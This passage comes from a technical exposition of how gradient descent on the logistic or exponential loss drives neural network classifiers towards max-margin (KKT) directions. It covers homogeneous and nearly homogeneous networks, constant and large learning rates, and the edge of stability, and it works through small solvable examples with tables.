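The smoothed margin cannot rise without limit, because it never exceeds the normalised margin, which is bounded. The right-hand side therefore has a finite total even though log ρ goes to infinity, so there must be later and later times at which the direction of the weights barely changes. At such a time, θ is nearly parallel to its velocity Σ e^(−q)∇q, which is a combination of the gradients ∇q with positive coefficients. As the loss falls, those coefficients concentrate on the examples with the smallest margins. Both KKT conditions therefore hold approximately, and exactly in the limit.

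Lyu and Li also give a finite-time version. The flow passes through a point that satisfies the first condition to within ε after log ρ has grown by an amount of order 1/ε². Since ρ grows only like (log t)^(1/L), the guaranteed time is doubly exponential in 1/ε², which is far too long to be a useful estimate of when a real network reaches such a point.

A small example makes the conditions concrete. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied the network

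f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

with two training examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. Consider the weights w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = ½ and w₂ = −½. Between the two examples f(x) = x, so both margins are 1 and the decision boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both. Each neuron switches on exactly at the example that the other one handles. If we use a slope of 0 for the ReLU there, the gradients of the two margins with respect to (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1). Half their sum is θ itself, so the KKT conditions hold with both coefficients equal to ½.

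Smorodinsky and colleagues checked the possible activation patterns and found no other KKT direction, so gradient flow converges to this one once the loss is below the threshold. Gradient descent with small steps also converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the decision boundary approaches 0 only at the rate 1/log t. The boundary is at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where the numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, so the boundary approaches 0 only because the denominator grows logarithmically. Convergence is therefore as slow as in the linear case, even though the neurons in this network can switch on and off.

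### A support vector machine with the network's own features

Lyu and Li give another reading of the KKT conditions. Let θ̄ be a limiting direction, and give each input x the feature vector ∇f(x; θ̄), the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The inner products of these vectors,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ̄)·∇f(x′; θ̄),

form the tangent kernel of the network at θ̄. The direction θ̄ is then exactly the direction that a hard-margin support vector machine would choose if it used those features.

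The proof takes a KKT point θ* and fixes the gradients at their values at θ*. This makes the margins q linear functions θ·∇q(θ*), so minimising ‖θ‖² with every margin at least 1 is a convex problem. By Euler's identity θ*·∇q(θ*) = L·q(θ*) ≥ L, so θ*/L satisfies the constraints. It also satisfies the other KKT conditions, with the coefficients for θ* divided by L, so it is optimal, since the problem is convex. In the two-neuron network L is 1, and the shortest vector whose inner product with both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1) is at least 1 is half their sum.

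This reading doesn't determine where training ends up, because the features depend on θ̄ and several directions may each be the best one for their own features. In an ordinary support vector machine, the features are fixed, so the data alone determine the answer. The kernel here also differs from the tangent kernel at the starting weights, which describes training well only while the weights stay near those values. In Ji and Telgarsky's experiment with 10,000 hidden neurons, the prediction surface late in training was not close to that of the max-margin predictor for the starting kernel.

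### The direction settles

Lyu and Li left open whether the direction converges. Their inequality limits the total of the squared turning rate, measured against log ρ, but not the total turning. For example, if the turning rate at log ρ = s is 1/s, the squares add up to a finite amount, but the total turning grows like log s, without limit. The direction could then circle forever, with each circuit taking much longer than the one before. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function, based on one known as the Mexican hat, on which gradient flow circles forever in this way.

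In 2020, Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction θ/‖θ‖ does settle down for the networks people use. Under Lyu and Li's conditions, and with the logistic or exponential loss, its path has finite length, so the direction converges to a single limit. The network must also be definable. Definable functions belong to a class in which every definable subset of the real line consists of finitely many points and intervals. This excludes functions that oscillate forever, such as sine on the whole real line. The class Ji and Telgarsky use contains polynomials and the exponential function, and it is closed under sums, products, compositions and maxima. ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers are therefore definable, as are the usual losses.

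Suppose the smoothed margin γ̃ rises towards a limit a. Ji and Telgarsky showed that there is an increasing function Ψ, with Ψ(0) = 0, such that late in training the distance travelled by the direction of the weights is at most a constant times the drop in Ψ(a − γ̃). Since Ψ(a − γ̃) starts finite and cannot fall below zero, the remaining distance is finite and the direction converges. Earlier theorems of this kind did not allow for both kinks and exponentials, so Ji and Telgarsky had to rebuild much of the theory. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence.

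Because the parameters converge in direction, the scaled output f(x; θ)/‖θ‖^L tends to a limit at every input x, including inputs outside the training set. Wherever that limit is nonzero, the predicted label eventually stops changing and the logit grows without bound, so the confidence tends to 100% whether or not that label is right.

Ji and Telgarsky also proved that, for networks whose gradients have no jumps, the gradient of the loss converges in direction and lines up with the weights. This theorem covers networks with squared ReLU activations, but not plain ReLU networks. For deep linear networks, it removes the assumptions about convergence that earlier proofs needed. Under gradient flow, each layer of a deep linear network converges in direction to a rank-one matrix, and the product of the layers converges in direction to the max-margin classifier.

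### Networks that are only nearly homogeneous

Neither result covers networks with skip connections or with biases above the first hidden layer. Ji and Telgarsky trained DenseNet, an image classifier with both, and its normalised margins stabilised much as a homogeneous network's do. They left explaining this as an open problem. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, solved much of it by allowing a limited error in Euler's identity.

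They call a network near-M-homogeneous if

|∇f(x; θ)·θ − M·f(x; θ)| ≤ p′(‖θ‖)

on every training input, where p′ is the derivative of a polynomial p of degree at most M with no negative coefficients. The error can then grow at most like ‖θ‖^(M−1), while the output can grow like ‖θ‖^M. The definition also requires polynomial bounds on the sizes of the output and its gradient.

The simplest case is one neuron with an output bias, f(x) = a·max(0, wx + b) + c. The first term is homogeneous of order 2 in the parameters and c is homogeneous of order 1, so ∇f·θ = 2f − c. Since |c| ≤ ‖θ‖, the network is near-2-homogeneous with p(r) = r²/2.

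When its weights are large, such a network resembles a homogeneous network called its homogenisation, defined as the limit of f(x; rθ)/r^M as r grows. In the example, the homogenisation is a·max(0, wx + b), without the output bias. It also omits a skip connection that bypasses trainable layers. If f(x) = u·x + u·W max(0, Vx), where u, W and V hold the trained weights, the term from the skip connection has order 1 and the other has order 3, so the homogenisation contains only the second. Cai and colleagues compute another polynomial, pₐ, of degree at most M − 1, from p, and prove that a network and its homogenisation differ by at most pₐ(‖θ‖) on the training inputs. For the neuron with an output bias, pₐ(‖θ‖) is ‖θ‖.

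The condition for the late phase now has to be stricter. With the exponential loss, training must reach a point where

ℒ(θ) < e^(−pₐ(‖θ‖)),

whereas a homogeneous network only needs a loss below 1. The neuron with an output bias would need a loss below 0.0067 when ‖θ‖ is 5. Because the loss is at least e^(−q_min), the condition forces the smallest margin to exceed pₐ(‖θ‖), which is the most that the non-homogeneous part can contribute. So the homogenisation must also predict every training label correctly.

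Cai and colleagues subtract the same quantity from the smoothed margin:

(log(1/ℒ) − pₐ(‖θ‖)) / ‖θ‖^M.

From that point on, this corrected margin increases under gradient flow, and the loss and the norm follow Lyu and Li's rates with M in place of L. The relative gap between the corrected margin and the normalised margin shrinks like (log t)^(−1/M). When M is more than 1, this is slower than 1/log t because the correction fades more slowly than the log N term. The direction again converges to a single limit.

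If the network is also continuously differentiable and its gradient approaches that of the homogenisation fast enough, the limit is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem for the homogenisation. Networks with smooth activations such as GELU can meet these requirements, but plain ReLU networks cannot. So for a ReLU network with skip connections, the proof shows that the margin rises and that the weights converge to a single direction, but not that this direction satisfies the KKT conditions.

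The definition covers VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers without batch normalisation, with M equal to the number of layers. It excludes normalisation layers and the softmax attention in standard transformers because their outputs stay bounded however large their inputs are. Most large networks in use contain one or both.

Cai and colleagues also show that if some weights θ′ make the homogenisation fit the data well enough, then the original network satisfies the stricter condition at cθ′ for a large enough c. That guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They proved the latter for one small case, a two-layer leaky-ReLU network with skip connections that starts from zero weights, on linearly separable data in which every example has a mirror image with the opposite label. (A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where the ordinary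 ReLU is flat.)

### When does training get below the threshold?

All of these theorems assume that the network has already fitted its data, which training does not always achieve. In Nguyen and colleagues' network, max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g, the three training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1. If b falls to −|w| or below, both neurons are inactive at all three inputs. Then w and b receive no gradient, and only the output bias g can change. The loss can never go below log(27/4), or about 1.91, which is the loss when the network gives every input a probability of 2/3 for the label +1. Something similar happened in their experiments on handwritten digits, where 7 of 30 runs ended with every hidden neuron inactive and the other 23 fitted the data.

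Very wide networks can fit the data while their weights hardly move, as in Du and colleagues' theorem for the squared loss, so the tangent kernel at the starting weights describes training well. For the logistic loss, results of this type require a width that grows polynomially in 1/ε to reach a loss of ε. They cannot follow a network of fixed width all the way to zero loss, because its weights would have to move infinitely far. But the late-phase theorems apply once the total loss falls below ln 2, and Ji and Telgarsky point out that a tangent-kernel argument can cover training up to that point.

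In *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?*, Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2020) found conditions that do not need such large widths. They replaced the kink in the ReLU with a short curved section of width h and trained only the hidden layer. If the average loss on n examples starts below 1/n^(1+C), for some fixed constant C that they do not specify, gradient descent drives it to zero at least as fast as a constant over t. This holds at any width, with step sizes that grow slowly as the loss falls. The starting condition is somewhat stricter than Lyu and Li's, which requires the average exponential loss to be below 1/n. The modified ReLU isn't homogeneous, but the error in Euler's identity for a single neuron is at most h/2, and they prove that the downhill direction still points largely along the weights.

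Their second theorem covers gradient descent from random weights. The inputs have length 1 and form four tight clusters of similar size, two for each class, and the angle between the centres of any two clusters from opposite classes is nearly 90° or more. These conditions allow data that no linear classifier can separate, such as one class at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other at (0, 1) and (0, −1). At the start, each neuron is active on about half of the examples, and its output helps about as many of them as it harms. With high probability, the first gradient step improves the outputs of enough neurons on every example to bring the loss low enough for the first theorem to apply. The network's width only has to grow like a power of the logarithm of the number of examples and the input dimension.

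*When does gradient descent with logistic loss interpolate using deep networks* (2021) studies the same question for deeper networks with smoothed ReLUs. Chatterji and colleagues smoothed the kink to bound how much the gradient can change within a single step, which they could not do for a plain ReLU. In their preliminary experiments on artificial data, the smoothed networks behaved much like ordinary ones.

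## Do the results hold for a constant learning rate?

Real training takes steps of finite size, often with the same learning rate for long stretches. The discrete-step version of Lyu and Li's theorem excludes ReLU networks and requires a sufficiently small learning rate. Soudry and colleagues' theorem for linear classifiers also limits how large the learning rate can be.

Without such limits, a step can cause a correctly classified example to be misclassified. Take a linear classifier with the signed points (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), whose max-margin direction is (1, 0). At w = (5, 0.9) the margins are 1.9 and 0.1, so both examples are classified correctly. The second example has the larger gradient, and a step with learning rate 10 raises its margin to 3.8 but lowers the first example's to −1.3. The first example is now misclassified, and the loss has doubled from 0.78 to 1.57. Another difficulty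 in ReLU networks is that a step can carry a neuron across its kink, where the gradient changes abruptly.

### Steps on the unit sphere

Schechtman and Schreuder proved a result for homogeneous ReLU networks trained with a constant learning rate η of any size. The result also covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples. In the proof, they follow the direction θ̂ = θ/‖θ‖ instead of the weights θ.

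Let s again be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label on an example. By homogeneity, the gradient of each margin is ‖θ‖^(L−1) times as long at θ as at θ̂. Dividing the update rule by ‖θₜ‖ therefore gives

θₜ₊₁/‖θₜ‖ = θ̂ₜ + η̄ₜgₜ, with η̄ₜ = η‖θₜ‖^(L−2) Σ s,

where gₜ is the average of the gradients ∇q(θ̂ₜ), weighted by s. Rescaling the left-hand side to length 1 removes the part of gₜ that points along θ̂ₜ, up to an error of order η̄ₜ². So θ̂ moves along the surface of the unit sphere with an effective learning rate of η̄ₜ. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins get nearly all the weight in gₜ, and each step comes close to a step uphill on the normalised margin.

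The effective learning rate η̄ shrinks even though η is constant. In the one-neuron network, L is 2, so η̄ is ηs. With η = 0.1, η̄ is 0.027 at a logit of 1, 0.0018 at a logit of 4 and 0.000012 at a logit of 9. In general, if the normalised margin stays above some ε > 0, each s is at most e^(−ε‖θ‖^L). Schechtman and Schreuder show that ‖θ‖^L grows like log t, as it does under gradient flow, so η̄ₜ falls at least as fast as some power of 1/t.

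The effective steps still add up to infinity, because each one raises log ‖θ‖ by at most a constant times η̄ₜ, and ‖θ‖ grows without limit. Proofs for non-smooth functions usually require learning rates that shrink in this way, so that the errors from finite steps and random batches fade while the total distance available stays unlimited. Here the growth of the weights produces such a schedule even though the learning rate is constant.

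By the theorem, the normalised margin converges to a positive limit and the distance from θ̂ₜ to the set of KKT directions tends to zero. Software applies the chain rule formally, so at a kink the result need not be a true gradient. For example, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) equals z, but with the usual convention software computes its derivative at z = 0 as 0 instead of 1. The theorem allows for this, with the small qualification that its limiting points then satisfy the KKT conditions using the software's gradients in place of the true ones.

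### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The main assumption is that, from some step onwards, the normalised margin stays above a positive constant. For gradient flow, Lyu and Li could derive this from the loss being below the threshold at a single moment. With constant steps and kinks, fitting every label at one step doesn't guarantee anything about the next, as the two-point example shows even without kinks. Schechtman and Schreuder describe their assumption as one of stability, which they note is notoriously hard to prove.

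The assumption concerns only the late steps, so the earlier ones can be arbitrarily erratic. But it excludes a run in which the network keeps classifying every training example correctly while its normalised margin tends to zero. We cannot verify the assumption from a finite run, though a normalised margin that has risen for a long time is some evidence for it.

The theorem also doesn't prove that the direction settles on one KKT point, which Ji and Telgarsky proved for gradient flow. KKT points can form continuous families. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, the first with input and output weights both equal to a₁ and the second with both equal to a₂, and is trained on a single example x = 1 with label +1. The logit is a₁² + a₂², and every way of splitting the same total between the two neurons gives the same normalised margin of 1/2. The theorem doesn't rule out the weights drifting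 along this family forever. Here the drift wouldn't change any prediction, but that isn't guaranteed in general. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

### Sharpness and the edge of stability

Whether a fixed step is too large depends on the curvature of the training loss. We measure curvature by sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the loss's matrix of second derivatives. On the quadratic ½ax², whose sharpness is a, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa at every step. If a exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at each step. With a = 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and converges, while 0.11 gives −1.2 and diverges.

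Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of many networks during training on the full dataset. Sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. In a VGG image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping 2/η above that peak would require a constant learning rate below 0.0009, which Cohen and colleagues consider unreasonably small.

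With ordinary learning rates the sharpness reaches 2/η, and the weights then begin to oscillate along the most curved direction, as on the quadratic. But training does not diverge. The sharpness hovers at or just above 2/η, and the loss goes up and down over short periods while falling over long ones. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. In one run they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and the sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new threshold. The step size was evidently what had held it down. (Whether flatter solutions also overfit less is a separate question.)

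They could not explain why sharpness rises. For ReLU networks, the oscillations sometimes began slightly before sharpness reached 2/η, possibly because a quadratic approximation is poor where neurons switch on and off.

### Why a step that is too large becomes safe

With the cross-entropy loss, Cohen and colleagues found an exception: the sharpness usually drops near the end of training. The logistic loss shows why. If p is the probability that the network gives to the true label, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the Hessian of one example's loss is

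p(1 − p)∇q∇qᵀ − (1 − p)∇²q.

Both terms vanish as p approaches 1, unless the derivatives of q grow fast enough to compensate. In the one-neuron network with two equal weights, they do so only briefly:

| Logit | Confidence | p(1 − p) | Squared length of ∇q | Sharpness | 2/sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 2 | 0.269 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 4 | 0.301 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 8 | 0.123 | 16 |
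| 9 | 99.988% | 0.00012 | 18 | 0.0021 | 950 |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 0.0000001 | 32 | 0.0000035 | 570,000 |

The last column is the largest learning rate that the sharpness at that point allows. A learning rate of 10 is too large at a logit of 2 but well below the limit at a logit of 4.

For a homogeneous network, away from the kinks, the squared gradient grows at most like ‖θ‖^(2L−2), and the factor p(1 − p) is at most the example's loss. Multiplying this power of ‖θ‖ by Lyu and Li's rate for the loss under gradient flow gives 1/t at every depth. The sharpness must therefore eventually fall below the fixed threshold 2/η, if training gets that far.

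Cohen and colleagues saw both factors affect the sharpness of a network they trained to tell aeroplanes from cars. The largest eigenvalue of the averaged ∇f∇fᵀ kept rising until the end of training. But the margins also rose, so p(1 − p) fell and brought the sharpness down.

A step can be unsafe even when the sharpness is low. If the network is confidently wrong, p(1 − p) is small but the gradient is large, so the step may be enormous. The theorems on large steps therefore require a low loss rather than just low sharpness. Each example has weight 1 − p in the gradient and p(1 − p) in the curvature, and its loss is at least as large as both, since −log p ≥ 1 − p ≥ p(1 − p). For a linear classifier with inputs of length at most 1, once the loss is below 2/η, the sharpness is too, and the loss never rises again.

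The two-point dataset from the start of this section shows the whole sequence. With η = 10 and a start at w = (0, 0.1), gradient descent gives:

| Step | Margin of (0.2, 1) | Margin of (0.2, −1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1.389 |
| 2 | 2.22 | −0.77 | 1.256 |
| 4 | 6.67 | −3.82 | 3.840 |
| 8 | 7.14 | −1.31 | 1.551 |
| 10 | 5.83 | 1.11 | 0.288 |
| 11 | 3.49 | 3.66 | 0.056 |

The second weight swings back and forth, while the first rises at every step and increases both margins. Near the max-margin direction, the sharpness drops below 2/η once the confidence passes 88.7%. This threshold is 99.0% for η = 100 and 99.9% for η = 1,000, so a larger learning rate only delays the point at which steps become safe. After 11 steps, the loss is also far below its value of 1.03 with η = 1.

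### Any constant learning rate in a linear classifier

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that on separable data, gradient descent from zero with any constant learning rate drives the logistic loss to zero at least as fast as 1/t. The direction of w approaches the max-margin direction at the rate 1/log t, as it does with small steps. Their proof requires the support vectors to span the data and to have strictly positive coefficients in ŵ, though they conjecture that this requirement can be removed.

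The proof splits w into its component along ŵ and the rest, which on the two-point dataset are the weights w₁ and w₂. The update to w₂ always points towards zero and is never larger than η, so |w₂| never exceeds the larger of η and its starting value. Meanwhile, w₁ only increases, and its growth is logarithmic. Once w₁ is large enough, each update to w₂ is approximately a gradient step on e^(w₂) + e^(−w₂) with a learning rate of order 1/t. The oscillations die out because this effective learning rate shrinks, as it does on the sphere in Schechtman and Schreuder's proof.

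The logistic loss is essential here because its slope never exceeds 1. On the same dataset with the exponential loss, a learning rate of 10 and a start at (0, 1), the first step takes w₂ to −22.5 and the second takes it to about 17 billion. Wu and colleagues proved that on such data w₂ changes sign at every step and the loss goes to infinity. It is therefore unsafe to treat the two losses as interchangeable for large steps. Theorists often treat them that way because both lead to the same direction with small steps.

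### How long the loss oscillates

The early, unstable phase matters in practice because a larger learning rate helps only after that phase ends. From then on, the average loss falls roughly like 1/(γ²ηt), where γ is the best normalised margin, η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. A learning rate ten times as large therefore gives about a tenth of the loss at the same step.

Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu proved the first general bound in 2024, as Crawshaw and Liu (2026) recount in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*. While the loss is above a level of order 1/η, every step adds at least a constant times γ to the component of w along the max-margin direction. That component cannot exceed about η/γ, so this phase lasts at most about η/γ² steps. For a run of T steps, choosing η proportional to T can then give a final loss of order 1/T².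 Ignoring constants, reaching a loss of 10⁻⁶ takes about a thousand steps this way, compared with about a million for small steps.

This bound assumes the slowest possible progress at every step. Crawshaw and Liu showed that in two dimensions progress must be much faster. The region of low loss widens in proportion to how far w has travelled along the max-margin direction. Gradient descent can stay outside this region only by jumping across it, and each jump multiplies the distance travelled by at least 1 + γ². The first step from zero covers a distance of at least ηγ/2, so the number of jumps before this distance reaches its ceiling of about η/γ does not depend on η. For n examples, they bound the length of the whole phase by a constant times n/γ + log(1/γ)/γ², however large the learning rate. On 256 MNIST images, too, the phase did not get longer as they raised the learning rate exponentially.

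Two papers from October 2026 settled what happens in higher dimensions. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* proves that the unstable phase lasts at most a constant times (log η)^p steps once η is large enough, where p depends on γ and on the rank of the data. If γ is at least 1/√2 and no input is longer than 1, there is no unstable phase, because every signed point lies within 45° of the max-margin direction. No two signed points are then more than 90° apart, so a step that lowers the loss on one example never raises it on another.

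Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, found the exact rate at which the worst-case length grows with η when γ is small enough. For n examples in d dimensions, the length grows as (log η)^k, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. This disproves Crawshaw and Liu's conjecture that the length never depends on η. In the hard cases, the examples that dominate the updates keep changing. An example with a large margin contributes almost nothing while the others slowly reduce its margin, until it suddenly contributes again. In a simulation with three examples in three dimensions, the loss kept oscillating after every example was classified correctly.

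For γ = 0.1 and data of rank three, the formula for p gives an exponent of 15, whereas Wen and colleagues prove that 1 is enough. With the same γ and a rank of 114 or more, p is 228, and (log η)^228 is larger than η for any practical learning rate. Even the tight exponent is large in high dimensions. But these are worst cases, and the worst dataset may differ for each learning rate, so the MNIST experiment is probably a better guide to ordinary data.

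These rates all describe the loss, not the direction of the weights. The signed points (1, 0) and (0, 2) from before have a best normalised margin of 0.894. With the logistic loss and a learning rate of 50, the first step from zero reaches w = (25, 50), where the loss is already about 10⁻¹¹ but the normalised margin is only 0.447. The gradient is now so small that raising w₁ from 25 to 26 takes about 2.5 billion steps. Reaching a margin of 0.857, which gradient flow on the exponential loss reached by t = 10³, would take about 10³⁴ steps. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights still converge to the max-margin direction, but the constants in their theorem can grow exponentially with the learning rate. A large learning rate can therefore produce very high confidence early while leaving the margin far from its maximum.

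### Large steps in networks

*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the two-phase analysis to two-layer networks of any width with fixed output weights. The activation must be smooth, and the network must satisfy Euler's identity for order 1 to within a constant κ. GELU, softplus and a ReLU with a rounded kink all qualify.

Their result for the stable phase does not require linearly separable data. Once the average loss is below a threshold of order 1/η, it never rises. If it is also below 1/(2n·e^(κ+2)), it falls like 1/t, the weight norm grows like log t, and the normalised margin rises apart from a correction that shrinks over time. For GELU the second threshold is about 1/(19n), while Lyu and Li's threshold for the logistic loss is (ln 2)/n. The theorem does not show that the direction converges or that its limit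 points are KKT points.

To prove that training reaches that point, they need stronger conditions. The data must be linearly separable, and the slope of the activation must never come close to zero. Every neuron then gets a useful gradient at every step, much as in the linear case. The unstable phase lasts for a number of steps at most proportional to η, and a suitable learning rate again gives a loss of order 1/T² after T steps. They also give a dataset of two examples on which any run whose loss never rises has a loss of at least c/t after t steps, for some constant c > 0. Reaching the faster rate on that dataset therefore requires the loss to rise at some point.

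A plain ReLU fails the smoothness condition, and it also fails the slope condition because an inactive neuron has a slope of zero. The same two phases still appeared in experiments that the proof doesn't cover. The 2024 paper reports them for a four-layer GELU network trained on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images and for a small network trained on four points that no line can separate. In both experiments, the normalised margin rose during the stable phase.

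For deeper networks, the 2025 work by Cai and colleagues on nearly homogeneous networks includes a theorem for any constant learning rate. It uses the exponential loss and requires the network to be twice differentiable, with second derivatives that grow no faster than ‖θ‖^(M−2) when M is at least 2. Training must first reach an average loss below

min(1/(n·e²), 1/(Bη)) · e^(−pₐ(‖θ‖)),

where B does not depend on η. From there the loss and the norm follow the gradient-flow rates with ηt in place of t, a corrected margin rises, and the direction converges to a single limit. If the gradients also approach those of the homogenisation, as in the theorem for gradient flow, this limit is a KKT direction. This does not conflict with the divergence that Wu and colleagues found for the exponential loss, since the condition excludes the early phase in which that happens. But it leaves open whether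 a large learning rate ever gets the network there.

No theorem in this group covers the training of a general ReLU network at a constant learning rate from its initial weights to its limiting direction. Nguyen and colleagues prove such a result for their three-point network, including for some learning rates above the stability threshold. The table lists the assumptions and conclusions of each of the more general results.

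| Result | Model | Learning rate | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Li | Homogeneous, ReLU included | Gradient flow | Loss below the threshold | Smoothed margin rises; limits are KKT directions |
| Lyu and Li | Homogeneous, smooth | Small | Loss below the threshold | The same |
| Schechtman and Schreuder | Homogeneous, ReLU included | Any constant, random batches allowed | Normalised margin stays above a positive constant | Margin converges; direction approaches the KKT set |
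| Wu and colleagues | Linear, separable data | Any constant | Zero weights | Max-margin direction, at rate 1/log t |
| Crawshaw and Liu | Linear, two dimensions | Large constant | Zero weights | Length of the unstable phase does not depend on η |
| Wen and colleagues | Linear, any dimension | Large constant | Zero weights | Unstable phase grows at most like a power of log η |
| Cai and colleagues, 2024 | Two-layer, smooth, nearly homogeneous of order 1 | Any constant | Low loss, or any weights if the data are separable and the slope stays away from zero | Normalised margin improves and converges |
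| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | Deep, smooth, nearly homogeneous | Any constant | Loss below a stricter threshold of order 1/η | Margin rises; one limiting direction, a KKT direction under an extra condition |

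## What does the whole process look like in a network small enough to solve?

The network that Nguyen and colleagues studied has only three adjustable numbers, w, b and g, so one can follow it from its starting weights to its limit. It computes

f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g.

The training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1. No linear classifier can fit these labels, because the middle point's label differs from those of its neighbours. The network can fit them, because its graph is a V when b = 0. For example, w = 2 and g = −1 give f(x) = 2|x| − 1, which is 1 at both endpoints and −1 in the middle. Training uses gradient descent with a constant learning rate η to minimise the logistic loss summed over the three examples.

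### Three regions of weight space

The neurons' behaviour on the data depends on how b compares with |w|:

| Region | Condition | Output at −1 and 1 | Output at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active cone | \|w\| > \|b\| | \|w\| + b + g | 2·max(0, b) + g |
| Dead region | b ≤ −\|w\| | g | g |
| Linear region | b > \|w\| | 2b + g | 2b + g |

Outside the cone and on its border b = |w|, the network gives the same output at all three inputs, so it cannot classify both the endpoints and the middle point correctly. Every perfect classifier therefore lies in the active cone, and the loss outside it is at least log(27/4), about 1.91. A network inside the cone can still make mistakes if g is too high or too low, but for any w and b in the cone, some value of g fits all three labels.

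Inside the cone, each endpoint activates exactly one neuron. The middle point activates both neurons if b is positive and neither if it is not. The margins are then linear in (|w|, b, g) for as long as b keeps its sign, so we can write them with signed points, as for a linear classifier:

- each endpoint has the signed point (1, 1, 1);
- the middle point has (0, 0, −1) when b ≤ 0;
- the middle point has (0, −2, −1) when b > 0.

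Training in the cone is therefore logistic regression on three examples, except that one example's features change whenever b changes sign. The shortest vector that gives all these signed points a margin of at least 1 is (2, 0, −1), the V-shaped network above. The middle example's margin is always the smaller of its two candidate values, so this vector also solves the network's max-margin problem. In this model the KKT direction is the global optimum, which the general theorem does not guarantee.

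### How the weights move

Let B be the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label at each endpoint, and let A be that probability at the middle point. One step in the cone adds 2ηB to |w| and η(2B − A) to g. It also adds 2ηB to b if b ≤ 0, or 2η(B − A) if b > 0.

While b ≤ 0, it rises exactly as fast as |w|. Since |w| has to grow without limit for the loss to reach zero, b eventually becomes positive. But b cannot stay positive, because |w| + b − 2g is constant while b > 0, and the loss can fall only if that quantity grows. So b crosses zero repeatedly.

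Late in training, g must fall half as fast as |w| rises for the weights to line up with the limiting direction (2, 0, −1), which requires A = 3B. Then b rises by 2ηB on each step that starts with b ≤ 0 and falls by 4ηB on each step that starts with b > 0. So b is positive about a third of the time, and its oscillations around zero keep shrinking.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that, for any constant η, a run that stays in the cone satisfies

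|w| = 2 log(ηt) − log 3, b = 0, g = −log(ηt) + log 3,

up to errors that vanish as the number of steps t grows. The loss approaches 5/(ηt). The proof splits the weights into a part along the max-margin direction and a remainder, as Wu and colleagues did for linear classifiers. The remainder converges to the lowest point of a convex function that has a kink at b = 0, and the lowest point lies exactly on the kink.

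### A run in numbers

The table follows a run with η = 1 from w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = 0. We can calculate the early rows directly from the update rule, and the last two come from the formulas.

| Step | \|w\| | b | g | Endpoint margin | Middle margin | Loss | Boundary at \|x\| = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 1.907 | none |
| 1 | 1.05 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.30 | 1.380 | none |
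| 2 | 1.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2.01 | −0.81 | 1.431 | none |
| 3 | 1.75 | −0.84 | −0.27 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.414 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.44 | −0.15 | −0.01 | 2.28 | 0.01 | 0.882 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 12.7 | 0 | −5.8 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 0.005 | 0.457 |
| 1,000,000 | 26.5 | 0 | −12.7 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 0.000005 | 0.479 |

The sharpness starts above 2.2, which exceeds the edge-of-stability threshold of 2/η = 2, and the loss rises between steps 1 and 2. The network first fits all three labels at step 3. The boundary then moves from 0.63 to 0.07 in one step before settling near ½.

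Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the confidence at the middle point rises from 99.7% to 99.9997%, while the boundary moves by 0.022. The boundary's distance from ½ is ½ log 3 divided by |w|, or about 0.55/|w|, so it reaches 0.49 only after about 1.5 × 10¹² steps. The normalised margin rises from 0.415 to 0.432, towards a limit of 1/√5, or 0.447. If the weights had grown in length after step 1,000 without changing direction, the middle point's margin would still have grown by 93% as much.

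### What the learning rate and the starting point change

The formulas depend on η and t only through the product ηt, so a run with η = 0.1 has nearly the same weights at step 10,000 as a run with η = 1 at step 1,000. The learning rate changes how soon the network reaches a given confidence, but not the limiting boundary or the middle point's three-fifths share of the loss.

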